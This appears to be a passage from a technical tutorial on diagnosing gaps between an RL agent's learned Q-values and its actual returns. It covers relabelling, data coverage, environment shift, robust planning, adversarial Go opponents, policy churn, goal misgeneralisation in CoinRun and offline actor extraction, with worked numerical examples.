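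USHER's correction assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the next outcome. In the throwing task, USHER's values were too low, probably because the agent couldn't observe the wind, which stayed the same throughout each attempt. The correction also needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. The researchers limited the size of the weights to reduce noise, which brings back some bias.

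Blier and Ollivier's method, δ-DQN, directly raises the value of the goal that each visited state achieves, instead of relabelling whole attempts. It then draws a separate goal at random for the rest of the update. δ-DQN learned in a task with the freezing action, where HER failed. HER learned to push an object with a robot arm, but δ-DQN couldn't, because its estimates vary more and its network has to represent values that differ by several orders of magnitude. In a nearly deterministic task, HER may therefore still be the better choice despite its bias.

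### Counting the relevant data

The tester can start by counting how often the data contain the agent's action in that state. For a Q-table, this is the number of stored transitions with the same state and action. For continuous states and actions, the tester can count transitions within some distance, or fit a model of the recorded actions, as BCQ does, and check how probable the agent's action is under that model. Distances can mislead, because two almost identical Atari screens may have very different values if a ball is just within reach in one of them.

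The count has to include the later actions that the value depends on. The van's log has many departures from the yard, but the value of 9.8 depends on driving at 120 km/h, which the log doesn't contain. The tester can follow the greedy policy through a simulator or a learned model and report the lowest count along the way. Relabelled copies of the same event don't count as separate evidence.

The number of examples needed depends on how much chance affects the outcome. Nine trips on the short road without a flood are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a flood risk of up to 28%. At that risk the road would be worth only 1.5, so the learned value of 10 has weak support even though every recorded trip agrees with it. The blackjack agent that Yau and colleagues trained on a small, fixed buffer may have had a similar problem.

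For relabelled data, the tester can compare success rates with and without the relabelled samples (36% and 10% in the example). If the tester can retrain the agent, varying $k$ also helps. A value gap that grows with $k$ suggests that relabelling is the cause. The agent's behaviour may also change with $k$, so the tester should measure the gaps at the same states and actions.

### Disagreement between critics

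Critics trained from different initial weights usually give similar values where training data are plentiful, but may give very different values where there are none. If one critic values 120 km/h at 12 and another at −3, the data don't determine its value. The tester can measure this disagreement without running the agent, so it is useful for choosing which actions to investigate first.

Hussing and colleagues found that, across their 18 tasks, early disagreement between an agent's two critics within a single training run explained 77% of the variation in how much Q-values differed between ten separate runs ($R^2 = 0.77$). Part of this correlation could be due to reward size, since tasks with larger rewards tend to have larger values and therefore larger differences both between critics and between runs. They compared critics only with other critics, so the result doesn't show that disagreement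 predicts the distance from the true return.

Critics can agree and still be wrong. Write each critic's value as the true value plus a shared error $b$ and an error of its own, $e_i$. The difference between two critics is then

$$Q_1 - Q_2 = (b + e_1) - (b + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

so the shared error disappears. After nine trips without a flood, every critic will value the short road at about 10. Critics trained on the same relabelled samples will likewise agree on 36%. The two critics in Soft Actor-Critic share even more, because both learn from the same target. Training critics separately, each with its own targets and a different part of the data, makes agreement more meaningful. It still can't reveal a flood that none of the data contain.

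The result also depends on which actions are checked. Hussing and colleagues sample eight actions from the current policy and summarize the disagreement among them with a statistic that favors high values. They don't search all actions for the largest disagreement because that would mostly find actions the agent never takes. This suits their purpose, but a tester should also check actions just outside the policy's usual range, since the agent may start taking them after a small change in the policy.

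### Comparing covered and uncovered actions

If the tester can run the agent safely, the most direct check is to measure the value gap separately for actions with many examples in the training data and actions with few. The tester can force actions from both groups, as in the earlier test of rankings. A small gap for actions with many examples and a large gap for actions with few suggests that missing data are the cause. In a conservative agent, the gap for actions with few examples should be negative.

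Similar gaps in both groups don't rule out missing data. Setting out from the yard is a covered action, yet its value is 28.8 too high because of what comes later. Grouping the rollouts by the lowest count along the whole path is better, but the groups can still differ in more than coverage, since rare states are often harder or further from the end of the task.

Adding data gives stronger evidence. The tester records some transitions for the uncovered actions, adds them to the buffer and continues training. As a control, a second copy of the agent trains for the same number of updates with the same amount of extra data, but on actions the buffer already covered. If the gap shrinks only in the first copy, the missing transitions probably caused it. For the van, one trip at 120 km/h would show that the straight line was wrong.

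If new trips are too dangerous, the tester can delete all transitions for one well-covered action, retrain the critic and compare its new value for that action with the returns in the deleted data. The comparison is valid only if those returns came from the policy that the value describes. It shows how well the critic extrapolates over a known distance, but it may overstate the critic's accuracy over larger ones. For example, without the trips at 50 km/h, the van's straight line would still predict their reward of 5 exactly, but it would still be wrong by 32 at 120 km/h.

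## Checking whether the test environment matches the training environment

Even a large, correctly labelled log is evidence only about the environment that produced it. If the short road's failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the road's value falls from 7 to 1, and the long road, worth 5, becomes the better choice. A greedy van that has stopped learning keeps taking the short road, because its stored Q-values are still 7 and 5.

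With a failure probability of $q$, the short road is worth $10(1-q) - 20q = 10 - 30q$. This equals 5, the value of the alternative, when $q = 1/6$, so the short road is the worse choice above that probability. At $q = 0.15$ the short road is worth 5.5, so the learned value is 1.5 too high but the van still chooses correctly. At $q = 0.2$ it is worth 4, and the van loses 1 per trip by staying on it.

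### What can change

A rise in the failure probability is a change in the transitions. Other changes can produce the same kind of gap:

| What changes | Example | Learned value | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | The failure probability rises to 0.3 | 7 | 1 |
| Rewards | A delivery by the short road pays 7 instead of 10 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Observations | The van's rain gauge sticks at "dry" | 10 | 7 |
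| Other agents | A rival reaches half of the customers first, leaving the van nothing | 7 | 2.5 |

In the third row, the van had learned to take the short road only on dry days, when that road always earns 10. With the gauge stuck, the van takes it in all weather. The roads and payments haven't changed, but the van looks up the wrong entry in its table.

Changing the starting states does not change the true Q-values, because each one is defined for a particular state. It can still widen the average gap by leading the agent to states where its learned values are inaccurate. In the small grid described in the first section, the remaining errors were far from the start, so an agent that began the test in that distant area would encounter them immediately.

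To a single learner, a change in the other agents looks like a change in transitions or rewards. But other agents can respond to what the learner does, so the environment may keep changing after the learner adapts.

### How far a value can move

The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh in 1998, limits how much a policy's value can change when the transition probabilities change. It measures that change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

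$$d(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'}\left|P'(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right|$$

Here $P$ describes the training environment and $P'$ the test environment. For the short road, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Suppose that no state and action has a distance above $\varepsilon$, that the rewards stay the same, and that the highest and lowest rewards differ by $R$. Then for any fixed policy $\pi$,

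$$\left|Q'_\pi(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

To derive this, write each value as the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, and subtract one from the other. The rewards cancel, which leaves

$$Q'_\pi - Q_\pi = \gamma\sum_{s'}(P'-P)\,V_\pi(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}P'\left(V'_\pi(s') - V_\pi(s')\right)$$

The first term is at most $\gamma\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$, because the change in environment moves at most $\varepsilon$ of probability between states whose values differ by at most $R/(1-\gamma)$. The second is at most $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest difference between the old and new values. So $D \le \gamma\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the bound.

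The bound is usually very loose. If the van's payments are again attached to the states "clear" and "flooded" and $\gamma = 0.9$, the short road's value falls from 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, a change of 5.4. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $R = 30$, the lemma's bound is 540, although no two returns can differ by more than 300. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a distance of just over 0.01 makes the bound exceed the largest possible difference between returns.

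It is so loose because it assumes the worst change at every step of an endless future. Applying the subtraction repeatedly, without any bounding, gives the exact change:

$$Q'_\pi(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{x,u}\mathbf{H}'(s,a)[x,u]\;\gamma\sum_{s'}(P'-P)\,V_\pi(s')$$

where $P'$ and $P$ are the probabilities of reaching $s'$ after taking action $u$ in state $x$, and $\mathbf{H}'$ counts discounted visits in the test environment, in the same format as a belief map. From the yard, the van makes 0.9 discounted visits to the short road, so setting out loses 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86. Changes to roads that the van never takes contribute nothing.

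### A theory of the loss from changed environments

Qian, Storkey and He (2026) define a related quantity, the rational risk gap, in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. For each action the agent takes, they subtract its optimal Q-value from that of the best action, then add up these losses over an episode. The gap is the absolute difference between the expected total at test and the average total in training.

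The rational risk gap measures the agent's chosen actions, so it can differ from the error in a learned value. In training, the van loses nothing by taking the short road. At a risk of 0.3, it loses 5 − 1 = 4, so its rational risk gap is 4. Its learned value is wrong by 6. At a risk of 0.15, the rational risk gap is zero, although the learned value is still 1.5 too high.

Qian and colleagues split the gap into a part due to the changed environment and a part due to learning. For episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they limit the environment part to

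$$L_s H\,W_1(p_0', p_0) + H^2 L_s (L_p + 1)\,W_1(P', P)$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Here it measures the change in the starting states first, and then the change in the transitions. Unlike total variation, it is small when the agent ends up near where it would have been. The constant $L_s$ limits how fast values change between nearby states, and $L_p$ limits how quickly changed transitions alter the states the agent visits.

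The limit on the learning part is

$$L_\Pi H\sqrt{2\ln m} + 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h + 3H^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4H/\delta)}{2T}}$$

for $m$ actions and $T$ training episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant $L_\Pi$ limits the effect of a change in policy, and $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h$ measures how well the possible value functions can fit random noise at step $h$. The bound on the whole gap is twice the sum of the two parts. With 200 steps, 5,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the last term alone adds about 7,500 to it, when the largest possible total loss is 20,100.

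The theory assumes that training episodes are independent and that the policy changes very little from one to the next. Qian and colleagues call their assumptions reasonably mild, but the proof limits the policy's change per episode, measured by KL divergence, to $4\ln m/T^2$. With six actions ($m$) and 5,000 episodes ($T$), the limit is about 0.0000003. The DQN agents in their experiments probably exceed it, because they act almost greedily and their policy can change abruptly whenever two Q-values switch order.

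The experiments used two small grid tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one on 10% of steps, and at test it did not. One set of runs added an ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large network weights. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Strength of penalty | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
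|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | −42.8 | 206.7 | −96.3 |
| 0.001 | 15.1 | −16.2 | 150.1 | −43.2 |
| 0.0001 | 17.2 | −18.1 | 204.5 | −41.9 |
| 0.000001 | 19.3 | −15.0 | 206.7 | −41.8 |

The strongest penalty reduced the gap in both tasks, though the Taxi result without a penalty varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 22.9). In Cliff Walking, the weakest penalty in the table more than halved the agent's losses in reward but left the gap unchanged. The gap is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the return. It can also be small for a bad agent. According to the paper, agents in Cliff Walking fall off so quickly early in training that their episodes are short and little loss accumulates.

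Qian and colleagues also varied the share of random actions in training from 0% to 70% and found that the gap grew as the share rose, as the theory predicts. In an appendix, they repeat the test with a variant that averages the test losses over the states an optimal policy would visit. According to the text, that variant correlates negatively with the change in environment. They call the two results consistent but don't explain the opposite sign.

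### Trained without noise, tested with it

*Reinforcement learning for autonomous preparation of Floquet-engineered states* (Bukov, 2018) compares an agent's forecast with its result more directly. It used Q-learning to control a simulated quantum pendulum. At each of 120 steps, the agent pushed the pendulum left, pushed it right or did not push it, aiming to bring it into an upside-down state. Its reward was the estimated probability of finding the pendulum in that state at the end, known as the fidelity.

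Agents trained and tested without added noise reached a fidelity of about 80%. Fidelity fell to about 73% with noise in the pendulum's initial state during both training and testing, and to about 71% when the simulator also replaced an average of one push per sequence with a random one.

Bukov then trained agents without this noise and tested them with it. Their Q-values predicted a higher fidelity than they achieved. If the predictions were still close to 80%, they were about nine percentage points too high. The agents achieved about the same fidelity as those trained with the noise, so training in the wrong environment had made their predictions less accurate without making their choices worse.

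Bukov suggests that random exploration during training had already made the agents robust to failed pushes. The agents also could not respond to the noise, because their state consisted only of the pushes they had requested. An agent that could observe a failed push and correct it might have gained more from training with noise.

### Levels the agent has never seen

Game levels can differ in layout and appearance while the rules stay the same. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why values transfer badly between such levels even when good behaviour transfers well. They compare two levels of the game Ninja that open with the same situation against different backgrounds, and the best action in both is to move right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the only reward is 10 at the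 goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the opening screens therefore have values of 7.9 and 6.1.

The only visible clues to this difference are details such as the background, so a network that has to predict both values learns that a black background is worth more than a blue one. That rule doesn't help on an unseen level. The agent can't see how long a new level is, so even an ideal learner could predict only an average. For these two levels, the average would be 7.0, which is wrong by 0.9 on each. Some value gap on unseen levels is therefore unavoidable, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent will play badly.

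The memorised details can affect behaviour too if the actor and critic share a network. Separating them doesn't work well, because the actor then loses a training signal that helps it learn useful features. Raileanu and Fergus instead train the actor's network to predict the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which depends less on the length of the level. They also add a second network that predicts which of two screens came first in an episode, and train the actor's features to make this prediction impossible. When trained on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, their method generalised better than any earlier one.

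This protects the actor from memorisation, but the separate critic can still memorise. An agent that acts greedily on Q-values has no separate actor, so memorisation leaves its choices unchanged only if the resulting error is about the same for every action in a state. A separate actor may still choose well where the critic is wrong, as on the changed CoinRun levels discussed in the next section.

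Lyle traces some memorisation to the start of training, when the targets have little structure and the network learns to fit them individually. She proposes distillation as a remedy. It trains a new network to copy the finished one, so the new network never trains on those early targets.

The critic's design also affects how well its estimates carry over to new problems. Shan and colleagues trained language-model critics on one set of mathematics problems, then tested them on easier and harder problems and on science questions. The critic that writes out its reasoning was only modestly more accurate than a standard critic on the training problems, but on the hard competition problems its mean squared error was less than half the standard critic's.

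### Robots with and without a critic

If critics memorise the training conditions, an agent trained without a critic might generalise better. Evidence from recent work on vision-language-action models is mixed. In *π-StepNFT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model using only the success or failure of each attempt. They compared it with two versions of PPO, which use a critic, on a simulated task of putting objects on a plate.

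| Test conditions | No critic | PPO, first version | PPO, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 84.3% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| Changed appearance | 75.3% | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| Additional objects or plates | 30.5% | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| Changed positions | 42.2% | 45.4% | 54.9% |

The method without a critic did better only when the scene's appearance changed. It also used a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic.

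Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *WCM*, compared training methods on three robot models. With π0, the same method without a critic succeeded in 50.4% of attempts outside the training conditions, compared with 39.3% for the better of the two versions of PPO. With π0.5, the figures were 59.5% and 53.4%, but this lead is uncertain because the table above, for the same model, shows no overall lead over the second version of PPO. With the third model, OpenVLA-OFT, PPO with a critic did better, succeeding in 77.1% of attempts outside the training conditions, compared with 60.6% for GRPO, which compares attempts with one another instead of using a critic.

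They propose a critic that sees several recent frames and also learns to predict what happens next. With π0.5, this critic raised success outside the training conditions to 64.4%, from 49.3% for PPO with a standard critic. Giving most weight to prediction led to better generalisation than giving most weight to the value. So any harm may come from what a critic learns when its only task is to match returns.

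Both studies measured success rates. Neither compared the critic's estimates with returns in the changed conditions, so we don't know how wrong the values were.

### Opponents that exploit the learned values

In a game, the opponent is part of the environment. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself, so its values describe games against similar opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it did not play Go well in general.

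The opponent's most effective strategy was to lead KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surround and capture them. Until shortly before the capture, KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win. This estimated probability of winning is a state value. KataGo checks it by searching ahead before each move, but the search also failed to reveal the danger in time.

The rules and the reward were the same as in training. KataGo's estimate may have been about right for a game against another copy of itself, which might well have missed the capture too. Positions of this kind were probably also rare in its training games, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the changed opponent and how much from missing data.

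*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program, mostly with variations of the same ring strategy. A tester who measures the value gap only against familiar opponents can therefore miss the largest errors. Training a new opponent against the frozen agent is a much stricter test.

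### Training on varied environments

Domain randomisation varies the parameters of the environment during training, so that the agent doesn't rely on any single setting. Suppose the van trains on equal numbers of days with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and can't tell them apart. The short road is worth 7 on the first kind of day and 1 on the second, so its learned value is the average, 4. The van therefore takes the long road and always earns 5.

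Avoiding the short road protects the van on bad days but loses 2 per trip on good days. The short road's learned value of 4 is also wrong every day, 3 too low on good days and 3 too high on bad ones. The value, and so the van's choice, depends on the share of good days in training. If 80% of the training days were good, the value would be 5.8, and the van would take the short road in all conditions.

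If the van can observe the day's risk, or infer it from recent trips, it can learn separate values of 7 and 1 and earn an average of 6 per trip. Randomisation therefore reduces accuracy less when the agent has information about its setting. Randomisation offers little protection against settings outside the training range, such as a failure probability of 0.5.

Qian and colleagues found that domain randomisation reduced the gap they measured in both grid tasks, and reduced it more in Cliff Walking. They measured the agent's choices, so this doesn't show that its values became more accurate.

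### Planning for the worst case

Robust values replace the average over environments with the worst case. The method, which Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed in 2005, starts from a set $U$ of possible transition probabilities and uses the least favourable ones in every update:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \min_{P \in U} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the short road has a robust value of 1, and the van takes the long road. If the true probability lies in that range and the learner has computed the robust value accurately, the robust policy's expected return is never below its robust value. The robust value is therefore useful as a guarantee but poor as a forecast. When the actual risk is 0.1, the short road's robust value is 6 too low, and the van again earns 2 less per trip than it would on the short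 road.

In longer tasks, the method may combine dangers that can't occur together. Suppose a delivery round has ten short roads, at most one of which is damaged and has a failure probability of 0.3. Without discounting, the worst possible round is worth 9 × 7 + 1 = 64. The usual calculation assumes the worst case for each road separately and gives a value of 10. If the van could instead take a round of ten long roads worth 50, it would choose the long roads and earn at least 14 less on average than on the short ones.

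The developer has to judge how large the set should be, because the method doesn't determine this. If the developer allows only risks from 0.05 to 0.15, the short road has a robust value of 5.5 and the van takes it. If the risk then rises to 0.3, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Finding what changed

Running the same policy in both environments shows how much of the gap comes from the environment, one of the four parts described earlier. If that part is large and a simulator is available, the tester can replace the transitions, rewards, starting states, observations and other agents one at a time to see which replacement produces the gap. Changes can interact, so the tester should also try likely combinations.

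Bellman errors can show where the environment changed. If the van's values were correct in training, its Bellman errors there were zero. On test transitions, the Bellman error is 7 − 1 = 6 for the short road and 5.3 − (−1 + 0.9 × 7) = 0 for the yard, even though the value of setting out is now 5.4 too high. The change makes the values wrong in every state that leads to the changed road, but it causes a Bellman error only at the road itself. Values that were already wrong in training also produce Bellman errors, so the tester should compare the test errors with those on training transitions.

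After deployment, it may be easier to monitor the events that determine a value than the returns. Suppose the operator raises an alarm if five or more of the van's 20 most recent trips on the short road fail. At the original failure risk of 0.1, any given set of 20 trips has a 4% chance of causing a false alarm. If the risk rises to 0.3, the chance of an alarm is 76%. If it rises only to 0.2, the chance is 37%, although the short road is already the worse choice at that risk.

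## Checking whether the agent acts on its Q-values

An agent that doesn't take the actions with the highest Q-values can earn much less than those values predict, even if the values are exactly right and the environment hasn't changed. This is the choice gap, and its simplest cause is exploration.

### Random steps beside a cliff

Cliff walking is a textbook task on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With no discounting, the best route goes up one cell, right 11 cells along the edge and down one cell to the goal, so its value is −13.

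Q-learning learns this value because its target uses a maximum, as if every later step were greedy. Suppose the agent takes a random action on 10% of steps. A quarter of those actions are steps down, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of the ten edge cells, and about a 22% chance of falling on one pass along the edge. (The start carries the same 2.5% risk, because the cell to its right is part of the cliff.) If the agent goes straight back to the edge after any stray step upwards, the falls, repeated attempts and wasted steps bring its average return to about −52. The learned value is then about 39 too high for this agent, although only 7.5% of its steps differ from the greedy action.

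Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, learns the value of the policy that the agent actually runs. Its update replaces the maximum with the value of the next action taken, $a'$, whether that action was greedy or random:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Sarsa's value would settle near −52 for an agent that kept to the edge. A route along the top row is longer but much safer, so Sarsa learns to stay away from the edge.

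| Route | Return with no random steps | Average return with 10% random steps |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | about −52 |
| Along the top row | −17 | about −22 |

Q-learning's values correspond to the first column and Sarsa's to the second. If the developer turns exploration off after training, the Q-learning agent earns the −13 it predicted. A Sarsa agent that takes the top row earns −17, which is 5 more than it predicted and 4 less than it could have earned along the edge.

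Rollouts with and without exploration measure this part of the gap, as described earlier. Logging how often the agent's action differs from the greedy one also helps. If the agent chooses uniformly at random among $m$ actions with probability $\epsilon$, the share of non-greedy actions should be $\epsilon(1-1/m)$, or 7.5% here. A much larger share means something other than exploration is also causing non-greedy actions.

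### How small an error can flip a choice

The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state. For the van's two roads, it is 7 − 5 = 2. An error of 2.1 in the short road's value is enough to send the van down the wrong road, even though it is less than a quarter of the standard deviation of that road's return, which is 9.

Action gaps are often much smaller than this, because an agent that acts many times a second can undo most mistakes on the next step. Suppose the van can also wait at the fork, for a reward of 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Waiting one step and then taking the short road is worth 0.99 × 7 = 6.93, so the action gap is 0.07. If the learned value of waiting is 0.1 too high, at 7.03, the van waits. Its state and Q-values are then unchanged, so it keeps waiting and never receives any reward.

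Detecting an error of 0.1 by averaging returns on the short road would take 32,400 trips, yet here an error of that size leaves the van with no income. A van with frozen values would stay at the fork. One that is still learning would recover quickly, because each update moves the value of waiting towards 0.99 times itself. With a step size of 0.1, that value drops below 7 after five updates.

### Policy churn

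A deep network's greedy actions change surprisingly often during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the share of states in which the greedy action changes after a single update. They compared the greedy actions of the current and target networks on states from the replay buffer, at moments when the target network was exactly one update behind.

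Across 15 Atari games, the share of states whose greedy action changed after one update averaged about 9% for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. It was still around 5% late in training, when scores had stopped changing. At 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in each state. Specialists expected much slower change. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

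The researchers ruled out several explanations for churn. It stayed high when they fixed the training data and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with complete returns. Most changes in the highest-valued action were between actions with different effects. Churn fell sharply only when they switched from deep learning to linear function approximation. They think the most likely cause is a combination of noisy updates and a network in which each update affects every state.

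Small action gaps make churn worse. Advantage Learning, which widens the gaps by lowering the values of worse actions, reduced churn substantially. But the lowered values are useless as forecasts because they are deliberately too low.

Much of the churn in an agent's preferred actions is harmless. For example, a falling character may not respond to the controls, and going up then left may lead to the same place as going left then up. Churn can even help, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more things. In many games, Double DQN learned well with no random actions after the first 2% of training. When it also had to act with the rarely refreshed target network, which removed most of the churn from its behaviour, its performance collapsed in most games.

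*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a cycle of churn in which updates change values in states outside the training batch, the policy changes as a result, and both changes bias later updates. The cycle can also occur in actor-critic training, where the actor and critic churn separately.

The practical danger for a tester is comparing different versions of the network. If the Q-values come from one saved network and the rollouts from a copy only a few updates older, the agent may seem not to follow its Q-values in a tenth of states or more, even though each version acts greedily on its own Q-values.

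### Why an actor can disagree with its critic

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value departs from its current Q-values only when it explores. An actor-critic agent can also depart from them without exploring, because its actor is a separate function that training moves only gradually towards the actions its critic scores highest.

Suppose the van has an actor that takes the short road with probability $p = 0.9$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and training adjusts $\theta$. One flood then lowers the critic's value for the short road to 4.3, below the long road's 5. The gradient of the expected value with respect to $\theta$ is

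$$p(1-p)\left(Q_{\text{short}} - Q_{\text{long}}\right) = 0.09 \times (-0.7) = -0.063$$

With a step size of 0.1, the update lowers $p$ only from 0.9 to 0.8994, so the van still usually takes the short road, even though its critic now gives that road the lower value. The delay is useful here because the short road is in fact better, and a single flood lowered the critic's estimate too much.

The critic can also lag behind the actor. If the actor switches from the short road to the long one, the true value of setting out from the yard falls from 5.3 to 3.5, and the critic needs new updates to learn this. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "moving target" problem and gives the critic the policy as an extra input, so that it doesn't have to relearn its values after every policy change.

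*TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (Parisi, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) points out that an inaccurate critic may push the actor in a wrong direction from which it never recovers. In one of the paper's examples, 3 of 10 training runs failed to reach the best policy even though the critic was a simple linear function. The proposed remedy penalises the actor's objective where the critic's Bellman error is large.

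Some actors are designed to sometimes choose actions that the critic values less. In Soft Actor-Critic, the ideal policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is here the entropy coefficient. If the short road is valued at 7 and the other at 5, this policy takes the short road 88% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 62% of the time with $\alpha = 4$, so a choice gap on 12% or 38% of trips is intended behavior.

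### The coin, the wall and the way right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest case of an actor and critic that learned different things. The experiment used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

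Agents were trained with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, then tested with the coin moved to random places. They still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin still had some effect on them, since they missed it slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

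Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, although they caution that the maps are hard to read and that the coin may still have mattered somewhat.

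So the critic seemed to have learned to value reaching the wall. To find out whether the actor was heading for the wall too, the researchers made the wall passable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell once it had gone through. The agent kept moving right and went through all 114 times it reached the wall. If the actor had been following the critic's estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

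PPO's critic estimates state values, not Q-values, but we can use them to work out the values of actions. A step near the wall gives no reward unless it reaches a coin, so if movement is predictable, the Q-value of any other step is $\gamma$ times the value of the state it leads to. With the $\gamma$ of 0.999 used here, staying beside the wall would have had a higher Q-value than walking on to a state the critic rated clearly lower.

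During training, "move right" and "go to the wall" produced the same behaviour, and the episode ended at the coin, so neither the actor nor the critic was trained on anything past it. They extrapolated differently even though they shared all of the network except their final parts. PPO also doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so nothing in the trained agent could correct the mismatch.

This is a serious problem for inferring an agent's goal from its value function. Someone who inspected only this critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have predicted its behavior wrongly every time. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

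The evidence is narrow, though, because the researchers compared the actor with the critic in only one game, using one training algorithm and one network design, which had no memory. The 114 cases are repeats of the same test, not independently trained agents. Their other experiments, in which a mouse heads for the corner where the cheese used to be or an agent hoards keys that it doesn't need, tested only behaviour. The result also doesn't carry over to an agent without an actor, such as a DQN agent, which would have stopped at the wall if it had valued it this way.

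### Good values that the actor doesn't use

Disagreement between an agent's Q-values and its actions also matters when the agent performs badly on its own task. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, researchers had usually blamed poor returns on the learned values. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested whether the problem might instead be policy extraction, the step that turns those values into a policy.

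They trained the critic first and the actor afterwards, so that several actors could learn from the same critic. One actor, advantage-weighted regression, imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the values affect the weight. Another follows the critic's gradient towards higher values, with a penalty for straying from the data. A third samples several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

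With weighted imitation, an actor can miss the best action even when the critic rates it correctly. In the van's speed log, 30, 40 and 50 km/h have values of 3, 4 and 5. With $\alpha = 1$ and $V = 4$, the weights are 0.37, 1 and 2.72, so an actor that outputs a single average speed settles at 45.8 km/h, although the critic correctly rates 50 higher. Following the critic's gradient would take the van to 50, but without a strong enough penalty the actor would continue to speeds that the data don't cover. A high $\alpha$ brings the weighted average closer to 50, but then a few transitions dominate the training and the actor tends to overfit.

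Park and colleagues did 15,488 training runs in eight environments and separately varied how much data the critic and the actor received. The gradient method did about as well as weighted imitation or better in 15 of 16 settings. The table gives some of the average scores. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates optimal values without querying actions missing from the data, while the offline form of Sarsa estimates the values of the policy that collected the data.

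| Task and critic | Weighted imitation | Critic's gradient | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, Sarsa | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Large ant maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze, Sarsa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, changing the actor while keeping the same critic changes the score by more than half. But in the ant maze, which combines long routes, rare rewards and poor data, no actor could make up for Sarsa's values.

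The actor may also fail only in unfamiliar states. Park and colleagues let offline agents continue training with new experience in six tasks and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the actions improved only in states the agents themselves visited, while the error on states from the original dataset barely changed. The actors had apparently already learned what they could about familiar states.

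This suggests a cheap test. With the critic frozen, Park and colleagues adjust each action at test time by a small step in the direction that raises its Q-value:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

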